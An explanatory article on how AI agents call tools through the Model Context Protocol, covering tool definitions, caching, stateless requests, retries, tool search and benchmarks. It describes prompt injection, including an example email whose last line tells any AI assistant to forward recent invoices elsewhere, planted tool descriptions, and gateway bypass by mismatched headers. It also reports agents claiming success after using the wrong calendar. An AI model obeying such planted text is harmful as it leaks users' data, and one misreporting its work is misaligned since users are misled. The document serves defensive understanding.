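# AI agents and the tools they call: easy access across services and its security risks

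## What happens when one request uses many services

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. A tool is an operation such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar event. Without tools, a model can only write text. Rafael Granados describes this older arrangement in *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that maintains shared standards for agents. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The model doesn't receive the results, so it guesses, and a wrong guess can waste hours of the user's time.

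Agents take over that manual work, and one sentence from a user can now set off calls to several companies. Here is such a sentence, from someone who is having building work done:

A user might ask an AI agent, "Find the builder's invoice in my mail, save it to my files, enter it in the accounts program, put the due date in my calendar and tell Dana in the team chat."

Suppose the company that makes the assistant also runs this user's mail, files and calendar, so the tools for those services are first-party. The accounts program and the team chat belong to two other companies, which makes their tools third-party. Suppose also that the invoice is for $4,200 and is due on 30 November.

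### The common interface

If developers have to write a separate connector between every assistant and every service, ten assistants and a hundred services need up to a thousand connectors. With a shared interface, developers implement it once for each assistant and each service, or 110 times in total. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, is the most widely used interface of this kind.

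David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which released it as a public standard in November 2024 with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. OpenAI announced its support four months later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called this notable because the protocol came from OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. By December 2025, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had also adopted it. That month Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The project's maintainers kept control of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). They have since moved to two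 releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organizations in October 2026. MCP's official developer kits had 97 million monthly downloads when Anthropic donated the project, and close to half a billion in July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). The later count covers kits in four programming languages and the earlier one only two, and automated builds inflate any download figure, so these figures are a better measure of developers' activity than of how many people use agents.

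The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application the user works in; it runs the model and connects it to tools. Inside the host, an MCP client uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to hosts, and it can run on the user's own computer or on a company's remote machines. A host that reaches both the accounts program and the team chat therefore contains two clients. Under the MCP project's architecture, the host also keeps the full conversation, controls which connections exist and handles the user's consent. The maker's own mail, files and calendar may also sit behind MCP servers or a private interface, but the user would see no difference.

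### Seven calls

The host first gives the model the user's sentence and the tool definitions, which contain each available tool's name, plain-language description and input format. The model replies with a structured request for one tool call. The host checks the call against its rules, passes it to the right service and adds the result to the conversation, then runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer to the user instead of requesting another call. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the same route for a request to plan a trip abroad, from the application to the model, then through the client and server to the tools, and back again.

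For the invoice, the loop goes round seven times.

| Call | What the model reads in the result | What the host does | Who receives data from the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | A list of matching messages | Runs the search under the user's existing sign-in | The assistant's maker |
| Read the message | The builder's own words, with the amount, the due date and the attachment's name | Fetches the message | The assistant's maker |
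| Save the file | A reference to the saved copy | Has the attachment copied from mail to files | The assistant's maker |
| Create the bill | A bill number | Sends the builder's name, the amount and the due date, perhaps after asking the user | The accounts company |
| Create the event | A reference to the event | Sends the title and the date | The assistant's maker |
| Look up Dana | Matching team members, each with an identifier | Sends the name "Dana" | The chat company |
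| Send the message | Confirmation of delivery | Sends Dana's identifier and the text, perhaps after asking the user | The chat company, and Dana |

The assistant's maker learns more than the last column shows. Every result goes back into the conversation, including the bill number and the chat company's list of people called Dana, and here the maker's own model reads all of it. The other two companies see far less. One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the accounts company has no reason to learn that Dana exists. But this separation depends on the host, and the NSA warns that a client can share messages freely enough to expose them to several servers at once. Even with a careful host, the model handles data from every server. It copies the due date from the mail into calls to accounts, calendar and chat,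 as the user asked. The same copying could send private data to the wrong company.

Saving the file is a little different because the model can move a document without reading it. In November 2026 the MCP maintainers described a draft extension for sending files to servers, which had no reference implementation at the time. The host gets the user's approval, the client makes the call with only the file's details, such as its type and size, and a large file then goes directly to its destination. When no user is present, the agent's policy decides whether to allow the transfer. In the example, the agent may therefore know about the invoice only from the covering email. If the builder put the amount only in the PDF, the agent has to open it, which raises the number of calls from seven to eight.

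The last call depends on the one before it. The lookup returns an identifier for Dana, and the model copies it into the call that sends the message. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) welcomes this pattern of passing a visible reference between calls, since the host can log it and the model can reason about it. She adds that a reference needs limits and an expiry date, or it becomes a token with unlimited power. If the team has two Danas, the model must pick one or ask the user. A server can also prompt the user. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives the example of a tool that stops to ask "Delete 3 files?" before it continues. Since the July 2026 revision, a server may do this only while it is handling a request, so users should not get unexpected prompts.

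### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of text. Before each turn of the loop, the host assembles that sequence from the maker's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool's output, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. A well-written database program keeps commands separate from the values they work on, so a customer's name can't run as a command whatever it contains. A language model has no separate place for commands, so it receives the builder's email in the same sequence as the user's request, and both are in ordinary English.

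Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An attacker places text where a model will read it, intending the model to follow the instructions in it. Suppose the email ends with a line telling any AI assistant to send copies of recent invoices to another address. The user might never scroll that far, but the model reads the line along with the amount and the due date, and it has a mail tool available. The attacker needed only an email address, not a password or access to the user's accounts. The NSA describes the same confusion between agents. If a system accepts an agent's output without checking it, it may treat that output as a prompt to execute, and a planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next.

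### Who runs the tool, and who wrote the text

First-party tools are safer than third-party ones in several ways. The assistant's maker runs the code behind the mail, file and calendar tools and already stores the data. The user's sign-in to the assistant can cover all three. The maker also reviews changes to the tools, such as an update to the mail tool.

By contrast, another company runs the accounts program's server and pays for it, the user needs an account there, and that company can change the tool at any time. The NSA found that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without a new approval, and that users often don't hear about it. An assistant's maker can choose which servers to list for its customers. Claude's directory had over 950 by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Whoever runs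 a listed server still controls its code. When a third-party server runs on the user's computer, the data may stay there, but the code still comes from someone else.

None of this determines who wrote the text that a tool returns. The maker's own mail tool returns messages from the builder and from anyone else who knows the user's address. Shared files and calendar invitations also bring in text from outsiders. A host that trusted every first-party result would therefore be trusting the least controlled text in the example. By contrast, the accounts tool, which another company runs, may return only a bill number.

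### Four kinds of friction

A user can lose time setting up a connection, signing in, choosing a tool and confirming an action. Three of these four steps also protect the user.

Mail, files and calendar come with the assistant, so the user doesn't have to set up a connection. For accounts and chat, the user has to find the right server, add it to the host and perhaps adjust some settings, once for each service. This step determines which companies can take part, so it is a real check, but it covers the server only as it was that day. An employer can handle the setup for its staff. In the enterprise arrangement that Anthropic describes, an administrator authorizes a connector once, and employees find it already connected when they first log in. There is still a check, but one person now makes it for everybody, so a mistake affects all of them.

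Signing in to each outside company's service takes perhaps a minute, and the user must do it again whenever the credential expires. Signing in identifies whose books the accounting program should open, and it can let the user limit what the assistant may do there. It takes developers more time than users. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reports that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Authorization is optional in MCP, and some developers skip it. The NSA says that many implementations leave out authentication entirely. A server with no sign-in is easier to use, but anyone who can reach it can use it.

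Choosing a tool is the friction that an agent removes most completely. The assistant used the mail search before the mail reader without being told to. The user loses little protection, because picking a program from a menu was never much of a check, though a person who opens the accounts program by hand does know which company is about to receive the invoice. The user can also lose the effort saved if the model enters the bill in the wrong program, because they then have to find the mistake and undo it.

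Confirming an action takes only a few seconds, but users have to do it with every request, so the time adds up fastest. A host that asks before every call would interrupt this user seven times. If it asks only before calls that change something, it asks four times, for the file, the bill, the event and the message. If it asks only before changes that reach another company, it asks twice, for the bill and the message. Confirmation is also the only check where the user can see the actual values before anything happens, including the $4,200, the particular Dana and the exact wording. A user can catch a wrong name or a planted instruction there, but only by reading the prompt instead of clicking "allow" out of habit.

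Whether the approval prompt appears depends on the software around the protocol. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The agency found that many implementations ask for consent both to connect an account and to carry out an action, while some have no way to build in such approvals. The two-prompt rule would interrupt the user less often than the seven-prompt one in the invoice example, but it would also let the maker's own mail tool send a message to anyone in the world without asking.

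## How tools are described, found and called

### What a shared interface saves

With a shared interface, each assistant and each service needs only one implementation, so connecting six assistants to forty services takes 46 implementations instead of 240 adapters. Newcomers gain the most, because a forty-first service needs one MCP server instead of six adapters, and a seventh assistant needs one MCP client instead of forty adapters.

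This count leaves out sign-in, differences in data and testing. Each of the forty services still has its own accounts and its own rules about who may see what. Services also organize their data differently. One accounting program may store a bill with a due date, while another stores a supplier invoice with payment terms of 30 days and calculates the due date. MCP delivers either version but doesn't translate between them, so the model has to infer from the tools' descriptions that they mean the same thing. Developers no longer write code for each of the 240 pairs of assistant and service, but each assistant's model can still misread each service's tools in its own way, and developers can find these errors only by testing the pairs.

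### What a tool definition contains

Suppose the assistant's maker has put its calendar behind an MCP server. The tool that adds the invoice's due date might have this definition, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "title": "Create calendar event",
  "description": "Adds an all-day event to the user's calendar and returns its ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
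    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "event_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false, "openWorldHint": false }
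}
```

The fields come from *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification. The model writes the `name` when it requests the tool. The specification recommends that each name be unique within its server, have at most 128 characters, and use only plain letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the host then has to tell them apart, for example by adding its own prefix to each name. The name a server gives itself isn't a reliable prefix, because another server may have the same one.

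The model chooses a tool largely by reading its `description`. Whoever runs the server supplies this text, and it goes straight into the model's input, which is why attackers plant instructions there.

The `inputSchema` describes the arguments the tool accepts. Here the date pattern requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, so "30 November" and "11/30/2026" both fail. The last line of the schema disallows any extra argument the model adds, such as a reminder time. An optional `outputSchema` describes the results. If a server supplies one, its structured results must match it, and the specification recommends that clients check this.

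The `annotations` are hints about what the tool does. By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that changes things, may destroy something, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The calendar server overrides two of these defaults because adding an event destroys nothing and involves nobody else. A dishonest server could override the same two for a tool that deletes the whole calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the documentation for MCP's TypeScript kit, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. The hints help most when the host already trusts the server, because they can then spare the user some approval prompts.

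### Finding a server and listing its tools

The host needs a server's address before the client can request a list of its tools. A user or administrator can type in the address or pick the server from a directory that the assistant's maker keeps. The host can also look up the server in a registry, a public catalogue where developers publish their servers' names, descriptions and locations. The MCP project opened such a registry as a preview in September 2025.

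A registry can also help identify a server's publisher. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the name and version that a server reports are unverified, and hosts shouldn't rely on them for security. A registry can partly fill this gap by requiring publishers to prove that they control the web domain in a server's name, though this doesn't show what the server's code does.

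To get the list of tools, the client sends a request that contains the message format (`jsonrpc`), a number that the answer will repeat (`id`), the operation (`method`, here `tools/list`) and, for long lists, a marker for the next page (`cursor`). The July 2026 revision also requires every request to include a `_meta` field with details such as the protocol version. The answer contains the tool definitions, another marker if more pages follow, and two fields about caching (keeping a copy of the list to avoid fetching it again).

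The first of these, `ttlMs`, is a lifetime in milliseconds. A value of 300,000 lets the client treat its copy as fresh for five minutes. The other, `cacheScope`, determines who may share the copy. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), "public" lets a company's gateway keep one copy for all its users, and "private" restricts the copy to requests with the same authorization. A server may list only the tools that a user's access token permits, so someone who granted read-only access might not see `create_event`, and a gateway shouldn't pass that shortened list to a colleague. The server still has to check permissions on every call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, MCP's Python kit marks every result as private and immediately out of date by default, so developers get no caching unless they change those settings.

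A client can also open a long-lived connection on which the server sends a notice when its tools change. The notice makes the client's stored copy out of date immediately, even if its five minutes aren't up. The host inserts the definitions into the model's input, where each one takes up space on every turn of the loop.

### The call itself

The model now requests `create_event`, and the client sends this:

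```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_event

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Builder's invoice due ($4,200)",
      "date": "2026-11-30"
    },
    "_meta": {
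      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "example-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, which machines along the route can read without reading the body. The `Accept` header lets the server send either one complete answer or a stream that can report progress first. In the body, the model supplied only the tool's name and the `arguments`, and the client added everything else. Under `_meta`, the protocol version and the client's capabilities are required, and the client's name is recommended. The empty braces after `clientCapabilities` mean that this client supports no optional features, so the server can't ask the user a question through it. A real call would also include the user's access token.

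If the call succeeds, the server's response repeats the number 5 and has a `resultType` of "complete". It includes a sentence for the model to read, such as "Created event evt_73", and the same identifier as structured data for other software.

Suppose the model had written 2026-11-31, which fits the pattern even though November has only 30 days. The server should report this as a tool execution error, which is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem. The specification recommends that the host pass such messages to the model so it can correct the date and call again. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error with a numeric code instead. The host may also pass this error to the model, but the model is less likely to recover from it.

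### From sessions to single requests

Under the November 2025 revision, the client had to send three messages to make the same call. It first sent an `initialize` request with its version, capabilities and name. After the server replied with its own details, the client confirmed that it was ready and could then call the tool. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that this handshake was mandatory, but that the server developer chose whether to issue a session identifier. If a server issued one, the client had to send it back in a header with every later request. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes every such connection as a session with its own identifier, but this was true only for servers that issued one.

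Sessions caused trouble for busy services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests among them. The copy that began a session kept its details in memory, so the service had to send each client back to the same copy or build shared storage for all the copies. Toniato (2026) adds in *The age of stateless MCP* that installing an update could shut down the copy holding a client's session and force the client to start again. Developers also disagreed about what a session was. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how two conversations could end up sharing data on one server, so that instructions from one influenced the other. A team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its server without sessions. That worked well, but the team couldn't see which clients were making which calls, so it began using session identifiers just to count them.

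The July 2026 revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. The drawbacks are that every message repeats a few lines, and that old and new software have to work together for a period. Toniato's client first sends a `server/discover` request, which every server on the new revision must support, and falls back to the old handshake if necessary. He warns developers not to mistake a timeout or a failed sign-in for an old server.

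The Model Context Protocol's maintainers froze a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final specification on 28 July. The project's account of the candidate matches the final text on the main changes, but its examples contain errors. Its sample call includes the client's name, which is optional, and omits the two mandatory `_meta` fields, as does the sample in the project's announcement of the final release. A server that follows the specification must reject both samples as malformed. Toniato's sample from August is complete. The account of the candidate also gives "inputRequired" as the value a server uses to request input. The final specification uses "input_required", and clients must treat unknown values as invalid.

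The final Model Context Protocol documents differ on which results must include cache fields. *Key Changes* lists five kinds, while the page on caching lists six, adding the result of `server/discover`. *Key Changes* also records that the maintainers renumbered three error codes during drafting, so software written from an early draft may check for the wrong codes.

### Routing headers and trace identifiers

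The sample call gives the tool's name twice, once in a header and once in the body. Before July 2026 the name appeared only in the body, so a gateway had to decrypt and read the whole message to learn which tool a client was calling, according to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal for the change. Now an employer can block `delete_event` and allow `search_events` by reading only that header.

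A gateway that relies on the header could let through a forbidden call if the caller put `search_events` in the header and `delete_event` in the body. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that reads the body must compare the two and reject the request if they differ. Earlier revisions had no such rule, so a gateway that enforces policy should reject requests that declare an older version. A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments, such as the region where a database query should run, into headers. Developers shouldn't do this with passwords or personal details, because machines along the route can read them.

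The `_meta` field can also hold a trace identifier, which the host creates once for a piece of work and attaches to every call in it. If the invoice never reaches the accounts program, an engineer can use the identifier to follow the request from the host through the client and server to any system behind them. The specification sets the identifier's format but doesn't require anyone to send one. Companies that receive the same identifier can also use it to match their logs.

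### Work that takes several calls

Some jobs need a server to remember earlier calls. If the accounts program builds a bill in stages, its first tool can return an identifier such as `bill_58`, which the model then includes in the call that attaches the invoice. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed replacing sessions with such handles. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the user is allowed to use the handle, which limits the damage if someone steals it. It also advises them to state in the tool's description how long a handle lasts, and to return a clear error when one has expired so that the model can start again. The maintainers write that handles work better than hidden session data, though they give no measurements. The method depends on the model copying `bill_58` exactly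 and on the host keeping it in the conversation.

A server may also need an answer from the user before it can finish. For example, the accounts program may need confirmation before it adds this builder as a new supplier. Servers used to hold a connection open and send their own request to the client. Now the server ends the exchange with a result of type "input_required", which contains the question and, if the server needs one, a block of data called `requestState`. The host shows the question to the user. The client then repeats the original call under a new number, adding the answer and returning the block unchanged. Any copy of the server can finish the job, because the repeated call contains all the information. The database company Supabase, whose server already ran without sessions, expects to use this to confirm a new project's cost with the user or check before a query deletes data.

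The block passes through the client, which could alter it. If the block affects permissions or what the server does, the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the server to protect it against tampering, for instance with a cryptographic signature. The server should also tie the block to one user, one request and a short period. The same user could still send it twice within that period, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record.

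Importing a year of old invoices might take twenty minutes, which is too long to hold a connection open. With the Tasks extension, the server replies at once with a task identifier, a status and a suggested interval for checking. The client checks at that interval until the task finishes, fails or is cancelled. The identifier still works if the connection drops, and a task can pause for input from the user. The July revision moved Tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension, so for now a server can rely on it only with clients that support it. The Model Context Protocol project intends to move it back into the core once it is stable and widely used.

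Plain text is awkward for some work, such as correcting six lines of an invoice. The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a small web page, which the host displays inside the conversation in a frame that can't access the rest of the host. The server declares its pages in advance, so the host can inspect them before running them. If the user presses "save" on a page, the resulting call is checked for consent and logged in the same way as a call from the model. A host that doesn't support the extension can still show the result as text.

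### What a dependable tool needs

These mechanisms suggest six requirements for any interface between agents and tools. The July 2026 specification makes only parts of them compulsory.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | What MCP requires | What it leaves to implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous names | The agent uses the wrong company's tool | A name for every tool | Keeping names distinct, within a server and across servers |
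| Strict schemas | "30 November" reaches a program that expects digits | A valid input schema, and a server that checks its inputs | How strict the schema is, and whether results have one |
| Errors the model can act on | The model repeats its mistake | A code and a message in every protocol error | Helpful wording, and passing tool errors to the model |
| Safe retries | One invoice becomes two bills | A new request number for each retry | Recognizing a retry as a repeat |
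| Versioning | The two sides read a message differently | The protocol version on every request, and a refusal that lists supported versions | Support for older versions, and any versions of the tools themselves |
| Notice of changed definitions | The agent works from an outdated or altered description | A cache lifetime on every tool list | Sending change notices, and seeking the user's approval again |

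Clients have less protection against changes to tools than against changes to the protocol. Since July 2026 the maintainers must wait at least twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it, but a tool definition has no version field. If the calendar's developers rename `date` to `start_date`, a client with a four-minute-old tool list will send the wrong argument, receive an error and have to fetch the list again. A change to the description is harder to notice, because the call still succeeds.

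The most serious gap concerns retries. Suppose the accounts server creates the $4,200 bill and the connection breaks before its response arrives. Earlier revisions allowed the client to reconnect and retrieve the lost response, but the July revision removed this. The client now has to send a new request with a new number, which the server can't distinguish from a request for a second bill. The same risk arises when a call pauses to ask the user a question. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that continuing after the user's answer is itself a retry. It also quotes the NSA's warning that idempotency, which means that repeating an operation has the same effect as doing it once, "is not directly enforced by MCP".

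A tool can carry an annotation that marks it as idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, but this is only a hint. In conference slides, Munjal gives the example of a refund tool falsely marked as idempotent, and notes that nothing in the protocol checks the annotation. He adds that a model may reword its arguments when it retries a call, so a server that looks only for identical requests can miss the repeat.

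Web services usually prevent duplicate operations with a key that the client chooses for each operation and sends again with every retry. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a server that recognizes the key of a completed request returns the earlier result instead of repeating the work. An MCP server can accept such a key as an ordinary argument. It is better for the host to generate the key than the model, because the model might make up a new one when it retries. For bills, a simpler check is possible, since the accounts program can refuse a second bill with the same supplier and invoice number.

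### Other ways to make the same call

A developer can also put the event in the calendar without MCP. With function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and other large model makers also offer, the developer sends tool definitions directly to the model maker's interface. The model returns `create_event` with its arguments, and the developer's own program carries out the call. MCP hosts commonly use the same mechanism with the model, and MCP adds a way to reach tools that other people run. A developer with one assistant and three in-house tools gains little from this. With function calling alone, the developer has no separate server to maintain, and no outsider can change a tool definition. But model makers use different formats, so a company that wants its service in six assistants has to write six adapters.

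Operating systems also let apps describe actions for assistants to call. With Apple's App Intents or Android's AppFunctions, the developer of a calendar app declares an action such as "create event", and the system can offer it to an assistant. The app carries out the action on the device, where the user has already signed in, so there is no new connection to set up. However, the user must have installed the app, which excludes an accounting program that exists only as a website. Developers must also write the action separately for each operating system, and the company behind the system controls which assistants may use it.

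Agents that write software often use command-line tools, programs that people normally run by typing commands. The whole call might be `calendar create --title "Builder's invoice due" --date 2026-11-30`. Models have seen many such commands in training. An agent can also read a program's help text when it needs it instead of carrying every definition in its input, and it can pass one program's output straight to another. The main objection is that a command line is harder to control. It can also delete files or send them to a stranger unless the host restricts it, and a host can check a named MCP tool with labelled arguments more easily than an arbitrary command. Command-line tools don't make retries safer either. CLI Agent Spec's *Idempotency & Safe Retries*, a guide for developers of such programs, describes a command that sends an email and then loses its connection. The agent runs it again,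 and the recipient gets two copies.

With an agent-to-agent protocol such as A2A, which Google published in 2025, the assistant sends a request such as "add this due date to the calendar" to the calendar company's agent instead of calling `create_event` itself. That agent then chooses its own tools. This suits long jobs that need several exchanges, such as finding a meeting time for eight people, and the company can keep its internal tools private. MCP's Tasks extension now covers some long jobs too. For a single calendar entry, the extra agent adds delay and a second chance of misunderstanding. The user's host also can't show the exact title and date for approval, because the calendar company's agent fills them in.

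## How an agent chooses and combines tools, and how it errs

### Picking a tool and filling in its arguments

A language model chooses a tool the same way it writes a sentence, by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. When it reaches the tool's name, the tool definitions and the conversation make some names much more likely than others. The user asked for a due date "in my calendar", and the description of `create_event` mentions the user's calendar, so the model is very likely to produce that name. No separate program compares the tools or checks the choice. The model can also answer from memory without calling a tool.

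The model writes the arguments in the same way. It copies Dana's identifier from an earlier result, and it turns "30 November" into 2026-11-30 by working out the year. Many model makers can restrict the output to text that fits the input schema, which prevents malformed dates. But if the builder's email asks for payment "within 30 days", the model has to find the invoice's date and count forward, and a wrong date would still fit the schema.

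Schemas also leave out conventions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a support-ticket tool whose schema accepts any text as a customer's ID, without specifying whether to write "12345" or "USR-12345". Developers can now include sample calls in a tool's definition to show the format. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%, though the company didn't publish the test tasks or how many there were.

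### Two calendars, two file stores

Suppose the user has also connected a work calendar run by another company. The model now has two tools for creating events, with nearly identical descriptions, and "my calendar" fits both. It has only weak clues, such as the wording of each description or which calendar it used last. If it picks the wrong calendar, the server still creates the event and returns an identifier, the agent reports success, and the user misses the due date because they never open that calendar.

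An agent that finds nothing because it searched the wrong place may conclude that the information doesn't exist. Scale AI, a data company that runs the MCP-Atlas benchmark, published an example in which a user asked about their advertising campaigns. The model GLM 4.5 searched a store of linked facts that held only a construction company's data, and told the user it could find no campaigns. GPT-5 searched the user's Notion workspace and found three campaigns tied for first place.

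Similar tool names within one service cause the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, where a mix-up could send a private message to a whole team. Models also struggle with ambiguous requests. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, a benchmark of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of ordinary tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of tasks that required resolving an ambiguity.

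An assistant's maker can settle such ties by instructing the agent to use the maker's own calendar unless the user names another. This makes the agent predictable and sends less data to outside companies, but it improves accuracy only if the maker's calendar is the right choice more often than the model's own guess. Suppose 80% of users with two calendars want their bills in the maker's. The rule then lowers accuracy by ten percentage points if the model would guess correctly 90% of the time, and raises it by ten if the model would guess correctly 70% of the time.

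The rule also affects competition. A rival's calendar receives events only when users remember to name it, and many won't notice they had a choice. It would be fairer for the host to ask once which calendar should hold bills and save the answer as a setting. The host can enforce that setting by hiding the other calendar's `create_event` unless the user asks for it. This is more reliable than an instruction that the model may not follow.

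### The cost of listing every tool

Most hosts load every tool definition into the model's input before the user types anything. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five servers. GitHub's 35 tools took 26,000 of these, an average of about 740 each, and Slack's 11 took 21,000, or about 1,900 each. In Anthropic's own work, definitions had reached 134,000 tokens before anyone trimmed them, two thirds of the 200,000 that the model in its example can take in at once.

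The model processes the tool definitions again each time it runs, which for the invoice is eight times, once for each call and once for the answer. At 55,000 tokens a run, the definitions alone add up to 440,000 tokens of input. Model makers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed, which reduces the bill but leaves no more room for the builder's email. Caching the tool list in the client saves a network request but none of these tokens.

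### Searching for tools on demand

One remedy is to give the model a tool that searches for other tools. In Anthropic's version, released in November 2025, the developer still registers every tool definition but marks most as deferred, which keeps them out of the model's input. The model starts with the search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and the three to five tools the developer expects it to use most.

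When the model is ready to enter the invoice, it searches for a word such as "bill". Ordinary software compares the search with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools, either by matching a pattern or by using a standard ranking formula that gives more weight to rare words. It returns the best matches as references, and the platform expands each reference into a full definition. The model then calls `create_bill` as usual.

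In Anthropic's worked example with just over 50 tools, search cut the input before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The company calls this an 85% reduction, although those two figures give 89%. In its internal tests with large sets of tools, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained fewer points, but search removed a similar share of its failures, 42% compared with 49% for Opus 4. Anthropic didn't publish the tasks, the number of tools or the number of runs, and it has since replaced both models several times.

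Search adds a step, so Anthropic recommends it for ten or more tools and sees less benefit with fewer. Search results also depend on the words server developers choose. If the accounts company named its tool `post_payable` and described it as "Posts AP entry", a search for "bill" would miss it, and the agent might tell the user it can't enter invoices. Search also doesn't help with the two calendars, because it returns both.

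### Letting the model write a program

Tool results take up space in the model's context, as tool definitions do. Anthropic describes a user who wants a meeting transcript copied from Google Drive into Salesforce, a sales database. The model reads the whole transcript as the result of one call, then writes it out again as an argument to the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes as it copies.

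Instead, the host can present each tool as a function that the model can call in code. The model writes a short program, and the host runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. Whenever the program calls a tool, it pauses while the host carries out the call, with the usual checks and approval prompts. The host returns the result to the program, not the model. When the program ends, only its printed output enters the conversation.

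Anthropic gives the example of finding which team members exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, it has to read more than 2,000 expense lines for 20 people and add them up itself. When code makes the calls instead, the program does the sums and the model receives only two or three names. The company reports that average token use on "complex research tasks" fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on its internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark it calls GIA.

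In its post about the transcript, Anthropic gives a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, but describes no test behind it, so the figure is best read as an illustration of a favourable case. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, measured a fall from 775,000 tokens to 175,000 in its own comparison. The model wrote 2.2 times as much because it had to produce code, and model makers charge more for output than for input. Even if output costs five times as much as input, the total bill in that comparison falls by nearly three quarters.

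Simon Willison, a software developer, had already replaced MCP with command-line programs for coding work. *Code execution with MCP* (Willison, 2025) describes the code-based method as a way to bring MCP and command-line programs closer together.

For the invoice, using a program would mostly save time. The model has to read the builder's email itself, because the amount and the due date are in ordinary prose. After that, one program could save the file, create the bill and the event, look up Dana and send the message, so the model would run four times instead of eight.

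However, the model no longer receives the results between those calls. If the lookup returns two Danas and the program takes the first, the message goes out before the model can check the choice. If the program crashes after creating the bill and the model reruns it from the start, it may create a second bill in the accounts program. Anthropic recommends the method for tools that are safe to repeat and for calls that can run at the same time. `create_bill` fits neither case unless its developers have made it safe to repeat.

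### What the benchmarks measure

Figures from a company's internal tests are hard to check. Public benchmarks on real servers are better evidence, although each measures something slightly different.

The largest, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 tasks that human experts wrote for 36 servers with 220 tools. Each task offers the model about 15 tools, of which it needs about four, and the rest are plausible alternatives. The request never names a tool, and 98.6% of the tasks require at least two servers. The researchers break each correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average, and another language model marks each claim as right, partly right or wrong. A task passes if the average mark is at least 75%. An agent that reported the right builder, amount and date but the wrong Dana would therefore pass, with three of its four claims right.

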